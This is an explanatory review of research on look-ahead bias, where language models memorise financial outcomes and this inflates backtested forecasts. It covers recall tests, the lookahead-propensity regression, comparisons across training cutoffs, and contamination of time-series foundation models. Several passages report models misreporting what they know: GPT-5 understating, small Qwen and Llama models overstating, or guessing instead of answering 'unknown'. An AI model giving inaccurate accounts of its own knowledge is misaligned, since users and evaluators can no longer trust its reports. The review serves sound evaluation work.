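A model may store a figure and still fail to reproduce it when asked. Kotawala demonstrated this with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and an invented monthly series that could not have been in its original training data. He fine-tuned copies of the model on texts that mentioned each value once, five times or twenty times. He then tested each copy both by asking for the value and by checking which of five candidate values it assigned the highest probability.

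After twenty mentions, the model reproduced all 30 tested values exactly. After five, its answers barely correlated with the true values, yet it gave the correct candidate the highest probability 67% of the time, against 20% by chance. When it ranked a wrong value first, that value usually belonged to a neighbouring month. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so a tester who can only ask questions may miss much of what a model has memorised.

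Qian and colleagues studied a related problem, which is whether models can tell what they know. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated American facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts cover twelve economic series, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies and the interest-rate decisions of the Federal Reserve. It has three tasks:

1. The model chooses the correct value from a short list.
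2. Each value appears twice on the list, once with a statement that the model knows it and once as a guess. One version of the question asks the model to recall the value and another asks it to predict it.
3. The prediction question adds an instruction to answer as of a past date.

To avoid rewarding easy guesses, the researchers excluded from the accuracy score the 47% of numerical facts for which the option nearest to the previous month's value was correct. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, they gave equal weight to rises, cuts and months without change. A model that guesses at random scores about 27%.

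| Model | Correct | Says it knows | Correct when it says it knows | Correct when it says it is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The second column covers all 2,226 facts and the others only the 1,340 that remained after the controls, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Even so, GPT-5's self-reports clearly understated its knowledge by a wide margin, while the two small Qwen models reported knowing about 70% of the facts but scored little better than chance. GPT-5's understatement was greatest for share prices, where it reported knowing only 5%. In the third task, the past date reduced GPT-5's self-reported knowledge to almost zero but hardly changed its accuracy.

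These results rule out asking a model what it knows and backtesting only on the rest. GPT-5 marked 46% of the facts from before its knowledge cutoff as guesses, yet it answered 75% of those correctly, compared with 33% of facts from after the cutoff. The filter worked better for GPT-4o, which was right on 37% of the facts it marked as guesses and 32% of facts from after its cutoff. The two figures were also close for Llama-3.3-70B, but the filter left only 22% of the facts.

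Some of the correct answers probably did not come from recall. Qian and colleagues note that their controls remove only the simplest guessing strategy, and a model could also do well by extending a trend. GPT-5 scored 33% on facts it could not have known, six points above chance, which suggests that such guessing accounts for only a small part of its overall score.

### A sentence with the number left out

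In many financial studies, researchers feed a language model's embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, into a separate statistical model instead of asking the language model for an answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether embeddings also contain past outcomes.

They wrote sentences that named a statistic and a date but stopped just before the figure, such as one about the first estimate of American GDP growth for the last quarter of 2020. They used an OpenAI model to turn each sentence into an embedding. They then fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression suited to large numbers of inputs, to the embeddings and true values from the previous five years, and used it to predict the missing number from the next sentence's embedding. If the embeddings held no useful information, the regression should have done no better than the average of the past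 five years.

For unemployment, the predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.39 for the five-year average. For inflation, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.33. The method failed for GDP growth, where the correlation was slightly negative.

The researchers also tried sentences that mentioned only the date, not the statistic. These worked almost as well, with correlations of 0.92 for unemployment and 0.88 for inflation. When they shuffled the embeddings among the dates, or replaced them with random numbers, the advantage disappeared. They interpret this as a sign that the embeddings link dates to the economic conditions of the time.

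The test does not exclude a simpler explanation. Unemployment changes slowly, so last month's rate predicts this month's very well. If the embeddings of neighbouring months resemble each other, the regression can come close to last month's rate even if the embeddings contain nothing about the economy. Shuffling would remove this advantage too. Comparing the results with last month's value would have been a stricter test than comparing them with the five-year average, so the evidence for memorised outcomes in embeddings is much weaker than the evidence from direct questions.

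### From stored figures to forecasts

Recall tests show that a model has stored a figure, but not that it used the figure in a particular forecast, so Gao and colleagues test for such use separately.

Whether a model uses the returns it has memorised can depend on the task. In Kotawala's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled monthly market returns with a correlation of 0.98, but when asked which of two months had the higher return, it was right only 52.5% of the time. In another task, it scored the mood of the stock market in a given month, again from the date alone. Its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with actual returns, which fell to 0.02 once Kotawala removed the part that the model's own recalled returns could explain. Memory probably shaped these scores, but the prompt gave the model no other information, whereas a real forecasting prompt would include news or accounts.

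Li and colleagues also asked their four models to forecast earnings per share for the companies and quarters in the recall test, giving them recent financial results and the company's own guidance from before each quarter began. GPT-5.6-Sol's average error more than doubled from the quarters it could recall to the later ones, but probably because the later quarters were harder to forecast, since the older Qwen2.5-72B's error grew by about as much. Sol could recall 87% of the earlier results, yet this gave it no detectable advantage in forecasting them. The comparison covered only 167 company-quarters, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

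*Caution Ahead* (2025) finds that commercial models reason very poorly with numbers and that look-ahead bias may explain much of their apparent predictive power. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that the models' accuracy in that study fell to chance when the figures in financial statements were altered. This is consistent with the models recognising the statements instead of analysing them. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the changes, because large ones would also remove the information that a genuine forecaster needs.

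Even a clear link between good recall and good forecasts would not prove that the forecasts used stored outcomes. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to recall the outcomes of 1,300 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket and to forecast 1,350 that were still open. A model's forecasts tended to be closer to the market's probabilities when it had accurately recalled the outcomes of similar past questions, and furthest from them when it had recalled the wrong outcomes. The open questions had no outcomes to remember, so the link may exist because a model that knows a subject well is better at both recalling its past and forecasting its future.

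## Testing whether forecasts are better where the model remembers the outcome

If a model uses stored outcomes when it forecasts, its forecasts should be better for the firms and dates it remembers than for those it doesn't. A researcher can check this within a single model, without access to its training data. Gao, Jiang and Yan proposed such a test in December 2025 in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. The June 2026 revision, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, uses a new measure of memory and reports new results.

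### A question with only a name and a date

The revised test measures memory with a question that contains a firm's name, its ticker symbol and a date. Gao and colleagues ask Llama-3.3-70B whether the closing price went up or down from the previous trading day. They tell the model to rely only on what it recalls and to reply "up", "down" or "unknown". They then read off the probability the model gives to each of the three words, and define lookahead propensity (LAP) as:

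LAP = P(up) + P(down)

The three probabilities sum to almost 1, so LAP is roughly 1 − P(unknown). A value near 0 means that the model will almost certainly answer "unknown", and a value near 1 means that it will almost certainly give a direction. The researchers argue that any directional answer must come from training, because the question contains no news or financial accounts.

Kodak's surge in July 2020 is their main example. They gave the model the headline of 28 July, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", and asked whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price in the short term. The model answered "good", with a confidence of 1.0, and explained that the loan improved Kodak's prospects. An analyst who knew nothing of the next day could have given the same answer for the same reason. The model also answered "up" with near certainty to the date-only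 question, which shows that it had stored the outcome, but not whether it used that memory to judge the headline.

The researchers calculated LAP for 91,357 headlines about 1,587 firms from 2012 to 2023. The average was 0.41, but in about 42% of cases the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown", and in about 23% LAP was at least 0.95. The yearly average peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. For 2024, after the model's cutoff, every value was below 0.0001.

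This collapse shows that LAP depends on whether a date falls within the training period, but a high LAP before the cutoff doesn't necessarily mean a correct memory, since a model could learn to decline questions about later dates and still guess about earlier ones. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether P(up) − P(down), the direction of the model's recall, predicted the actual return. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a one-unit increase in this difference was associated with a next-day return 0.306 percentage points higher (t = 3.59), so the model's recall was at least partly accurate.

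Recall was far from perfect, however. The spread of returns in the sample implies that the average daily move, up or down, was at least 0.85%, and a model that always recalled the right direction would have a coefficient of about that size. The model probably recalled many directions wrongly even when it committed to an answer. In the half with lower LAP, the coefficient was −0.159 (t = −0.33). The researchers take this as a sign that recall has no predictive content where the model abstains, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.306.

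### How memory enters the forecast

To connect memory with forecasting, Gao and colleagues adopt Sarkar and Vafa's division of the outcome Y into the best expectation available at the time, μ, and a surprise, ε. They assume that the model's forecast F contains part of the surprise:

- Y = μ + ε
- F = μ + γLε

L is how strongly the model remembers a particular outcome, from 0 to 1, and the researchers use LAP to measure it. γ, also from 0 to 1, is how much memory affects the forecasts in general. If γ is 0, the forecasts are proper expectations even if the model has memorised every outcome. If γ and L are both 1, the forecast equals the outcome.

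The test is a regression of the outcome on the forecast, LAP and the product of the two:

Y = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(LAP × F) + error

When LAP is 0, a one-unit change in the forecast goes with a change of β₁ in the outcome. When LAP is 1, that change is β₁ + β₃. The product of the forecast and LAP is called an interaction term, and its coefficient, β₃, shows whether the forecast's relation to the outcome becomes stronger as LAP rises. In the model, β₃ is 0 if γ is 0 and, under further conditions, positive if γ is positive. The researchers claim only to detect whether γ is positive, not to measure it.

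### Share returns and capital spending

In the first application, the model's forecast was its judgement of a headline, coded as +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The outcome was the next day's return. The regression included fixed effects for firms and dates, which remove each firm's and each day's average return.

Without LAP in the regression, a one-step improvement in the judgement was associated with a return 0.209 percentage points higher. When Gao and colleagues added LAP, the slope more than doubled from 0.141 where LAP was 0 to 0.303 where LAP was 1 (interaction 0.162, t = 3.64). An increase of one standard deviation in LAP (0.415) added 0.067 to the slope, or about 32% of the 0.209 estimated without LAP.

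The second application used 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. The model scored the first 1,000 words of each transcript on a five-point scale from −1 to +1, according to whether the company planned to raise or cut its capital spending. The outcome was capital spending two quarters later, as a percentage of assets, and the recall question named that later quarter. The slope without LAP was 0.547. The interaction between the score and LAP was 0.512, with a t-statistic of 2.01, just above the usual significance threshold. One standard deviation of LAP added 0.065 to the slope, or about 12%.

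The 12% figure overstates the role of memory in the earnings calls, where LAP averaged only 0.028 and exceeded 0.5 for 2.1% of calls. Multiplying the average LAP by the interaction roughly estimates how much memory would contribute if it caused the whole interaction. The result is 0.067 for headlines, about a third of the average slope, and 0.014 for earnings calls, less than 3% of the average slope.

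The researchers also considered whether LAP simply picked out the cases where the model was confident. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen judgement, and let the slope vary with confidence as well as LAP. The LAP interaction hardly changed, at 0.163 for headlines and 0.506 for earnings calls.

### Firms in the news and volatile years

Media coverage is harder to rule out, because it affects much more than what a model remembers. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked several models 197,011 questions about the annual revenues of 17,621 American companies. For Llama-3-70B, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high when a company's market value was ten times as large. The model also did better on companies whose regulatory filings investors opened more often.

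Extensive coverage of a firm gives a model more outcomes to memorise, but also more information about what the firm sells, who its competitors are and which news matters to it. The model may therefore judge headlines about well-known firms better, which would produce a positive interaction even if it remembers nothing about the next day's price. Shah and colleagues also found that the odds of a model giving a figure that was off by 10% or more rose by about a fifth with a tenfold increase in market value. A high LAP may thus partly reflect a greater tendency to answer questions about prominent firms.

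The fixed effects do not remove this problem, because they subtract each firm's average return but do not allow the judgement of a headline to be more informative for one firm than for another. Coverage could also bias the test the other way. If the prices of well-known firms adjust to news within minutes, less of the reaction is left for the next day, and the interaction would understate the role of memory.

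Volatility raises a similar difficulty. LAP was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. Suppose good news raises a share by 0.2% in a calm year and by 0.4% in a turbulent one. The model's judgement is +1 in both cases, so the slope doubles even though memory plays no part. The proof rules this out by assuming that the variances of μ and ε do not change with LAP, and that a forecast free of memory equals μ. A judgement with only three values cannot meet the second assumption exactly. A stricter regression would let the slope vary by year and firm size, and then test whether LAP still mattered.

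### The check after the cutoff

Gao and colleagues propose a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where the suspected cause cannot operate. Well-known firms were still well known in 2024, but the model could not have memorised their 2024 returns. The interaction should therefore disappear after the cutoff if it came from memory, but at least partly persist if it came from coverage. It was not significant in 7,568 headlines from 2024 or in 6,744 earnings calls whose outcomes fell in that year, and the researchers conclude that it had disappeared.

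That conclusion is too strong, because LAP barely varied after the cutoff. For headlines, its standard deviation was about 0.000006. The estimated interaction was 10,172 with a standard error of about 9,600, so the test could not have distinguished an interaction of 0 from one of 0.162. The table restates the published results per standard deviation of LAP to make the two periods easier to compare.

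| | Headlines, before cutoff | Headlines, after cutoff | Earnings calls, before cutoff | Earnings calls, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the model's judgement alone | 0.209 | 0.436 | 0.547 | 0.230 |
| Added by one standard deviation of LAP | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.091 |
| t-statistic of the interaction | 3.64 | 1.06 | 2.01 | 1.35 |

The estimate for headlines, per standard deviation, was almost as large after the cutoff as before it, and the estimate for earnings calls was larger after the cutoff. Both post-cutoff estimates could be due to chance, so neither shows that coverage matters. For headlines, the 95% confidence interval after the cutoff runs from about −0.05 to 0.16, which includes zero and the pre-cutoff estimate of 0.067. A more informative placebo would use a measure that still varies in 2024, such as the number of articles about each firm or the firm's average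 LAP from earlier years.

One result after the cutoff counts against the claim that only memory can make the recall question predictive. For earnings calls, P(up) − P(down) significantly predicted capital spending in 2024 (t = 2.98), although the model gave "up" and "down" a combined probability below 0.00001 in every case. The sample covered too few quarters to subtract each firm's average, so the regression compared firms within broad industries. These tiny probability differences likely reflect lasting differences between firms, some of which always invest more than others. A firm's name can therefore help predict spending even when the model has no memory of the outcome.

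The slope for headlines also rose after the cutoff, from 0.209 to 0.436, and the difference is more than three times its standard error. If memory had inflated the earlier slope and nothing else had changed, the slope should have fallen. Memory may still have inflated it if headlines were more informative in 2024. But the slope can also vary widely for reasons other than memory. Before the cutoff, it was 0.141 where LAP was 0, about a third of its 2024 value, and memory could not have contributed to either figure. The smaller gap between 0.141 and 0.303 might therefore also have a cause other than memory.

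For earnings calls the slope fell by more than half. A fall is expected if the model was relying on memory, but the firms in the later sample also spent less (an average of 1.6% of assets, compared with 2.6%), and the later regression used industry averages instead of firm averages.

### When stronger memory lowers the slope

The test can also fail to detect memory. The proof that a positive γ makes β₃ positive requires that the slope not fall as LAP rises, but in the researchers' own model the slope can fall.

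Let V be the variance of μ and σ² the variance of ε, and consider outcomes that share the same memory strength L. A regression slope is the covariance of the outcome and the forecast divided by the variance of the forecast. Since μ and ε are uncorrelated:

- the covariance of Y and F is V + γLσ²;
- the variance of F is V + γ²L²σ²;
- the slope is (V + γLσ²)/(V + γ²L²σ²).

The slope is 1 when the model has no memory (γL = 0), because a proper expectation is right on average, and when it has complete recall (γL = 1), because the forecast equals the outcome. Between these extremes, the forecast contains only a fraction of each surprise, so the outcome moves further than the forecast and the slope exceeds 1.

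The following figures are calculated from this model for illustration, not estimated from market data. With V set to 0.01 and σ² to 1, the best possible forecast without memory explains about 1% of the variation in outcomes, which would be a good result for daily share returns.

| γL | Slope | Variation in outcomes explained by the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 9% |
| 0.09 | 5.5 | 55% |
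| 0.25 | 3.6 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

The forecast becomes more accurate at every step, but the slope peaks when γL is about 0.09 and then declines. In general, the peak is at γL = √(r² + r) − r, where r = V/σ², so it comes even earlier for outcomes that are harder to predict.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and LAP is 0 for half the outcomes and 1 for the rest. The slopes in the two halves are 1 and 1.11, so the interaction is only 0.11, even though the forecasts in the second half are almost perfect. If all the LAP values lay between 0.1 and 1, the slope would fall steadily from 5.5 to 1.11 and the interaction would be negative. An interaction of zero or below therefore does not prove that a backtest is free of memorisation.

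Gao and colleagues exclude the case where γ is exactly 1 and recommend estimating the slope separately for different ranges of LAP to see whether it ever falls. A researcher could also compare the share of variation that the forecasts explain in each range, since in this model that share keeps rising with memory.

The problem mainly affects forecasts of amounts, such as returns or earnings. A judgement limited to −1, 0 and +1 cannot grow as it reflects more of the surprise, so its slope should keep rising as memory corrects more of its mistakes. The headline application is therefore less exposed to the problem.

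### Models that almost always answer

Access to probabilities is a more practical obstacle with newer models. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) adapted LAP to 15 models from seven companies. To avoid relying on that access, Jia asked most of them the same question about a month's outcome 20 times and counted how often they gave a direction. Gao and colleagues suggest the same substitute, though it is coarser than reading the probabilities.

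| Model | Average LAP before the cutoff | Months with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.999 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.000 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.000 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.854 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.954 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 48% |

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4-mini gave a direction almost every time, so their LAP barely varies. Without that variation, a regression cannot show whether forecasts improve with LAP, so the test does not work for GPT-5.5, which has the most accurate recall. Questions about small companies, which models remember less well, might add some variation.

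The two smallest Llama models in the table also had high LAP, but their answers were no more accurate than chance. They were guessing, even though the instructions allowed them to say that they did not know. Jia therefore uses LAP to date the end of a model's knowledge only if the model's recall is better than chance. The regression on P(up) − P(down) serves a similar purpose in the test by Gao and colleagues.

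Jia also reports an interaction between LAP and the models' forecasts, which was significantly positive for Kimi-K2.6 and significantly negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The outcome in Jia's regression is whether the forecast was correct, so the sign of the interaction shows whether LAP is more closely related to accuracy when a model predicts a rise than when it predicts a fall. The negative result therefore does not contradict the findings for Llama-3.3-70B.

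Another design uses the direction the model remembers, so it still works when the model answers every recall question. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* builds a portfolio from the currency movements GPT-4o recalls and uses it as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. If a forecasting strategy earns nothing beyond what this portfolio explains, recall could account for all its profits. Any additional return may come from inference, or from memories that the recall question did not elicit.

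### Estimating whether a text was in the training data

The December 2025 version of the test used the wording of the headline to measure memory. It averaged the model's probabilities for the least probable 20% of tokens in the prompt. Text that a model was trained on tends to contain fewer tokens to which it assigns very low probabilities. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on a headline had probably also been trained on reports of what happened next.

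This is a form of membership inference, which means estimating from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. *MemGuard-Alpha* tests five such methods in finance, including the one above. It applies them to seven open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, using 42,800 prompts about 50 large American companies from 2019 to 2024. It measures success by the AUC, the probability that a case from within the training period scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

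The researchers' combined score reached an AUC of 1 only because the design was circular. The score included the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff, and the researchers had defined a prompt as within the training period if its date came before the cutoff. The time difference alone also gave an AUC of 1.

The researchers then held the date fixed and tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The AUC reached 0.99, but the cutoff did not contribute to this result. Qwen2.5-7B assigns almost any text a higher probability than GPT-2 does and also has a later cutoff, so the scores could produce a high AUC just by distinguishing the models. When the researchers adjusted for each model's usual score, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

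In TinyLlama alone, the scores still separated earlier from later prompts with an AUC of 0.93. If memory were responsible, the scores should also separate prompts from just before and just after the training cutoff, which differ in little except whether training could have covered them. For prompts within three months of the cutoff, however, the AUC was 0.38. The researchers conclude that the scores reflected gradual changes over time.

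The revised LAP avoids the first two problems because its formula does not use the cutoff and the test compares observations within one model. Gradual change may still affect the test, because LAP also varies from year to year. Comparing only firms and dates within the same year would reduce that risk.

*MemGuard-Alpha* also shows how hard it is to turn a memory score into a better trading strategy. Its first version reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for a strategy that used only forecasts from the models with the lowest memory scores. The researchers have withdrawn that result. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days.

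After they corrected these errors and the rule for selecting models, the Sharpe ratio was 0.37, compared with 0.22 for all seven models together. The difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Simply dropping the weakest model gave 0.38. Profit in a backtest is a poor measure of such a filter, because removing correct memories of past prices should make the backtest look worse.

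## Comparing results before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised outcomes from after its training cutoff. Researchers can therefore run the same model and trading strategy on dates before and after the cutoff, and treat a fall in performance as a sign of recall. Gao and colleagues' placebo test applied this reasoning to a regression, but most studies apply it to the profits of a whole strategy.

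Let A₁ and A₂ be what the strategy would have earned without memory in the earlier and later periods. Then:

- the result before the cutoff is A₁ + recall;
- the result after the cutoff is A₂;
- the fall is recall + (A₁ − A₂).

The fall in performance after the training cutoff measures recall only if the model would have performed equally well in both periods without recall. Researchers can choose similar periods to make this more likely, or they can use a control with no recall of either period to estimate the difference in performance between them, then subtract that difference from the fall.

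### Two periods with similar market returns

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training cutoff is October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the middle two quarters of 2021 and the last two quarters of 2024, when the market rose by 13.79% and 13.35%. All five did worse in 2024, with total returns 50–72% lower and Sharpe ratios 51–62% lower.

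Similar market returns do not guarantee that A₁ equals A₂, because an agent also profits from differences between shares and from trends within the period. Mostapha Benhenda's *Look-Ahead-Bench* shows this by including strategies that use no language model. It tested agents on five technology shares (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla) from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. Buying all five in equal amounts and holding them returned 25.32% in the first period and 24.75% in the second. The models chose new portfolio weights each month inside AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which several specialised agents advise a portfolio manager. The benchmark defines alpha as the return minus the buy-and-hold return, and measures decay as the change in alpha between the periods.

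| Strategy | Alpha in 2021 (points) | Alpha in 2024 (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Momentum (buys recent winners) | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
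| Mean reversion (buys recent losers) | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |
| Random positions | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |

The three standard models' results fell by 15 to 22 points, more than those of any strategy without a language model. Strategies without a language model have no memory of 2021, yet their results still changed by between −10.78 and +9.94 points, which shows roughly how much results can move for other reasons. The models' larger falls are therefore suggestive but not conclusive. Chance also matters when a model makes only six monthly decisions about five shares. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that, in a larger benchmark with 56 shares, changing only the random seed shifted a model's total return by an average of 5.2 points.

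The table doesn't support Benhenda's conclusion that larger standard models lose more performance because they memorise more. Llama 3.1 70B lost less than the 8B version and did better in 2024, so only DeepSeek fits the claim. Alpha in 2021 did rise with size, as one would expect if larger models memorised more, but the comparison covers only three models from two families.

The Pitinf models are point-in-time models with a stated cutoff of January 2020. Both test periods come after that date, so these models are a control, and their stable results suggest that 2024 was not much harder than 2021. The best evidence for this is Pitinf-Large, which beat buy-and-hold by a similar margin in both periods. Pitinf-Small almost matched buy-and-hold each time, but any model that spread its money evenly would have done the same. The models are proprietary products of PiT-Inference, which benefits commercially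 from this result, and readers have to take the cutoff on trust.

### A control that faces the same events

*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) uses a more careful design. Agents decided whether to bet on a share shortly before each of 598 earnings announcements by large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose training cutoff is January 2025, earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before the cutoff and lost 25.5 after it.

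The agent's fall of 58 basis points is not, on its own, evidence of recall, because the returns of a rule that bought before every announcement, without any model, fell further. The rule earned 71.2 basis points per announcement in 2020 and 4.1 in 2022, then lost 32.6 in 2026. Weighted by the number of announcements, its average return went from a gain of about 38 basis points before Gemini's cutoff to a loss of about 33 after it.

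The evidence comes from comparing the agent with a second version that received the same announcements with the company's name and the dates hidden. The version given the names and dates earned 30.3 basis points more before the cutoff (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 46.2) and 22.0 basis points less after it (−44.9 to +0.2). A change in the market would have affected both versions, so it cannot easily explain why the advantage disappeared. However, the two versions never differed by more than 7 basis points for the other three models in this comparison, and Wang ran each model only once.

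### A fall with no cutoff in between

Signals can also weaken sharply when no training cutoff separates the two periods. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) gave models news about S&P 500 companies before the market opened, with names and dates removed, and asked how each share would perform. They wrote down their hypotheses and selection rules before analysing any data. They then froze the plan and code with a cryptographic hash, which would reveal any later change, before unsealing the outcomes for January to July 2026.

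They scored each model by its information coefficient, the daily rank correlation between its predictions and the shares' moves, where zero means no skill. All the models that had clearly done well in the last quarter of 2025 did worse in 2026:

- Laya-Fin, which the researchers had fine-tuned on news and returns from July 2024 to June 2025, fell from 0.065 to 0.020.
- d1-ultra, a commercial model, fell from 0.097 to 0.039.
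- A general language model with a stated cutoff of April 2024 fell from 0.052 to 0.001 on a smaller sample.

The general model's training data ended before both periods, so it could not have memorised outcomes from either. d1-ultra and two other commercial models were released in October 2026, and their suppliers keep the training data secret, so these models may have been trained on data from both periods. Memorisation could explain their decline only if they had memorised 2025 outcomes better than 2026 outcomes.

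Selection explains part of such declines. The researchers had made Laya-Fin their main model because it scored highest among the eligible candidates in late 2025, and a top score usually reflects luck as well as skill. In a later exploratory analysis, they looked for conditions under which the models' signals had worked in both validation quarters. Eight combinations of model and condition passed a strict rule, but five of them changed sign in 2026. Trading versions of these signals all lost money after costs, although some had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 in the final validation quarter. A researcher who tunes a strategy on pre-cutoff data should expect a similar fall after the cutoff, even if the model has memorised nothing.

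None of the study's five main hypotheses held for Laya-Fin, and no planned strategy survived trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried. Dehkordi and colleagues have also registered, but not yet run, a direct test of memory. They will use news from after 21 October 2026 to check whether the commercial models' scores fall more than those of baselines that cannot have seen the 2026 outcomes. This comparison subtracts an estimate of A₁ − A₂.

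### Twenty years of backtests

A strategy's results can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the model's training. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a framework for testing trading agents over two decades of market data. Earlier evaluations often covered a few famous shares for less than a year. For example, the developers of the FinMem agent reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. The FINSABER team reran the test with GPT-4o and obtained 0.40.

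The team then tested agents on companies drawn at random from historical index lists, including companies since delisted. The average Sharpe ratio was −0.25 for FinMem and 0.09 for another agent, FinAgent, compared with 0.32 for buying and holding the same shares.

FINSABER keeps future data out of the input, but it does not remove what the models learned in training. Wang points out that the models have read about its test years. The poor results suggest that these agents gained little from whatever they remembered, but they don't show what happens when recall is impossible. Larger models usually recall more, yet the team found that they did not reliably outperform smaller ones, according to an article carried by Mint.

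### Random and chronological splits

A comparison across time also depends on how the tester divides the days. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents built methods for ranking futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted returns over the next 20 days. Everesteer, which ran the tests, had removed the contracts' names and the dates. When the validation days were chosen at random, the validation score exceeded the score on private test data by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs. The score is a rank correlation, so this is a very large error; Laya-Fin's best quarter scored only 0.065.

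The inflation can occur even if a language model remembers nothing, because twenty-day returns that start on consecutive days share 19 of their 20 days. If a tester sets aside a fifth of the days at random, about 96% of those days will have at least one neighbouring day in the training data, with almost the same inputs and outcome. With chronological splits, the median validation score over 115 runs was 0.009 below the private score. When the instructions also required a gap between the groups of days, no run's validation score was more than 0.049 above its private score. Everesteer's own method competed in these tests and beat every agent, so an independent replication would be useful.

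Forecasts whose outcome periods cross the training cutoff can make the comparison less clear. For example, a 20-day return that begins a week before the cutoff ends after it, so the model could have seen part of the outcome but not all of it. Researchers should leave these forecasts out.

### Models trained on numbers

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of numerical series, such as electricity use, traffic and share prices, to forecast new series without further training. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets that developers had used to train or test 22 such models. Only 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

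A dataset can be contaminated even if a model never trained on it, because different series respond to the same events. To demonstrate this, Meyer and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei 225. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one model and continued through 2020 for the other. Both models then had to forecast the S&P 500, which neither had trained on, during the COVID-19 crash.

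Up to 1 May 2020, the model with the later data had an average error about 12% lower (190 against 217), and it did better in eight of ten pairs of runs. After that date, the two models performed almost equally. The additional stock data made up less than 1% of the training observations.

The model with the later data might have learned the course of this particular crash, or it might have learned what crashes generally look like. Adding an equal amount of data from an earlier crash, such as 2008, would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, removing the target series from the training data is not enough. Meyer and colleagues recommend that test data start after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

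*Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter design to financial models in 14 stock markets. Each model receives the same price histories as a point-in-time benchmark, so a difference between their forecasts cannot come from the input. The study also tracks performance as the test window moves across the training cutoff.

### What else can change at the cutoff

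Some of the fall in performance after the cutoff may come from stale background knowledge, not only from the absence of memorised outcomes. The training data doesn't cover later products, mergers and changes of management, which an analyst on the forecast date would know about. The Pitinf models provide some evidence against a large effect, since they did no worse in late 2024 than in 2021, although their knowledge was three years more out of date.

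A model's stated cutoff may not separate the data inside its training set from the data outside it. DeepSeek 3.2 has a stated cutoff of July 2024, the month in which the later period of *Look-Ahead-Bench* began, so its training data may overlap with that period. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021. If Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model with the same stated cutoff, has a similar gap, it would have memorised little of the second half of the 2021 test period. Both errors make the two periods more alike and so tend to hide recall.

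Suppliers can also update a model between tests, so it is safer to test both periods at the same time on one fixed version. Dehkordi and colleagues checked for changes by repeating earlier requests. The check flagged one of their three commercial models, although its version had not changed.

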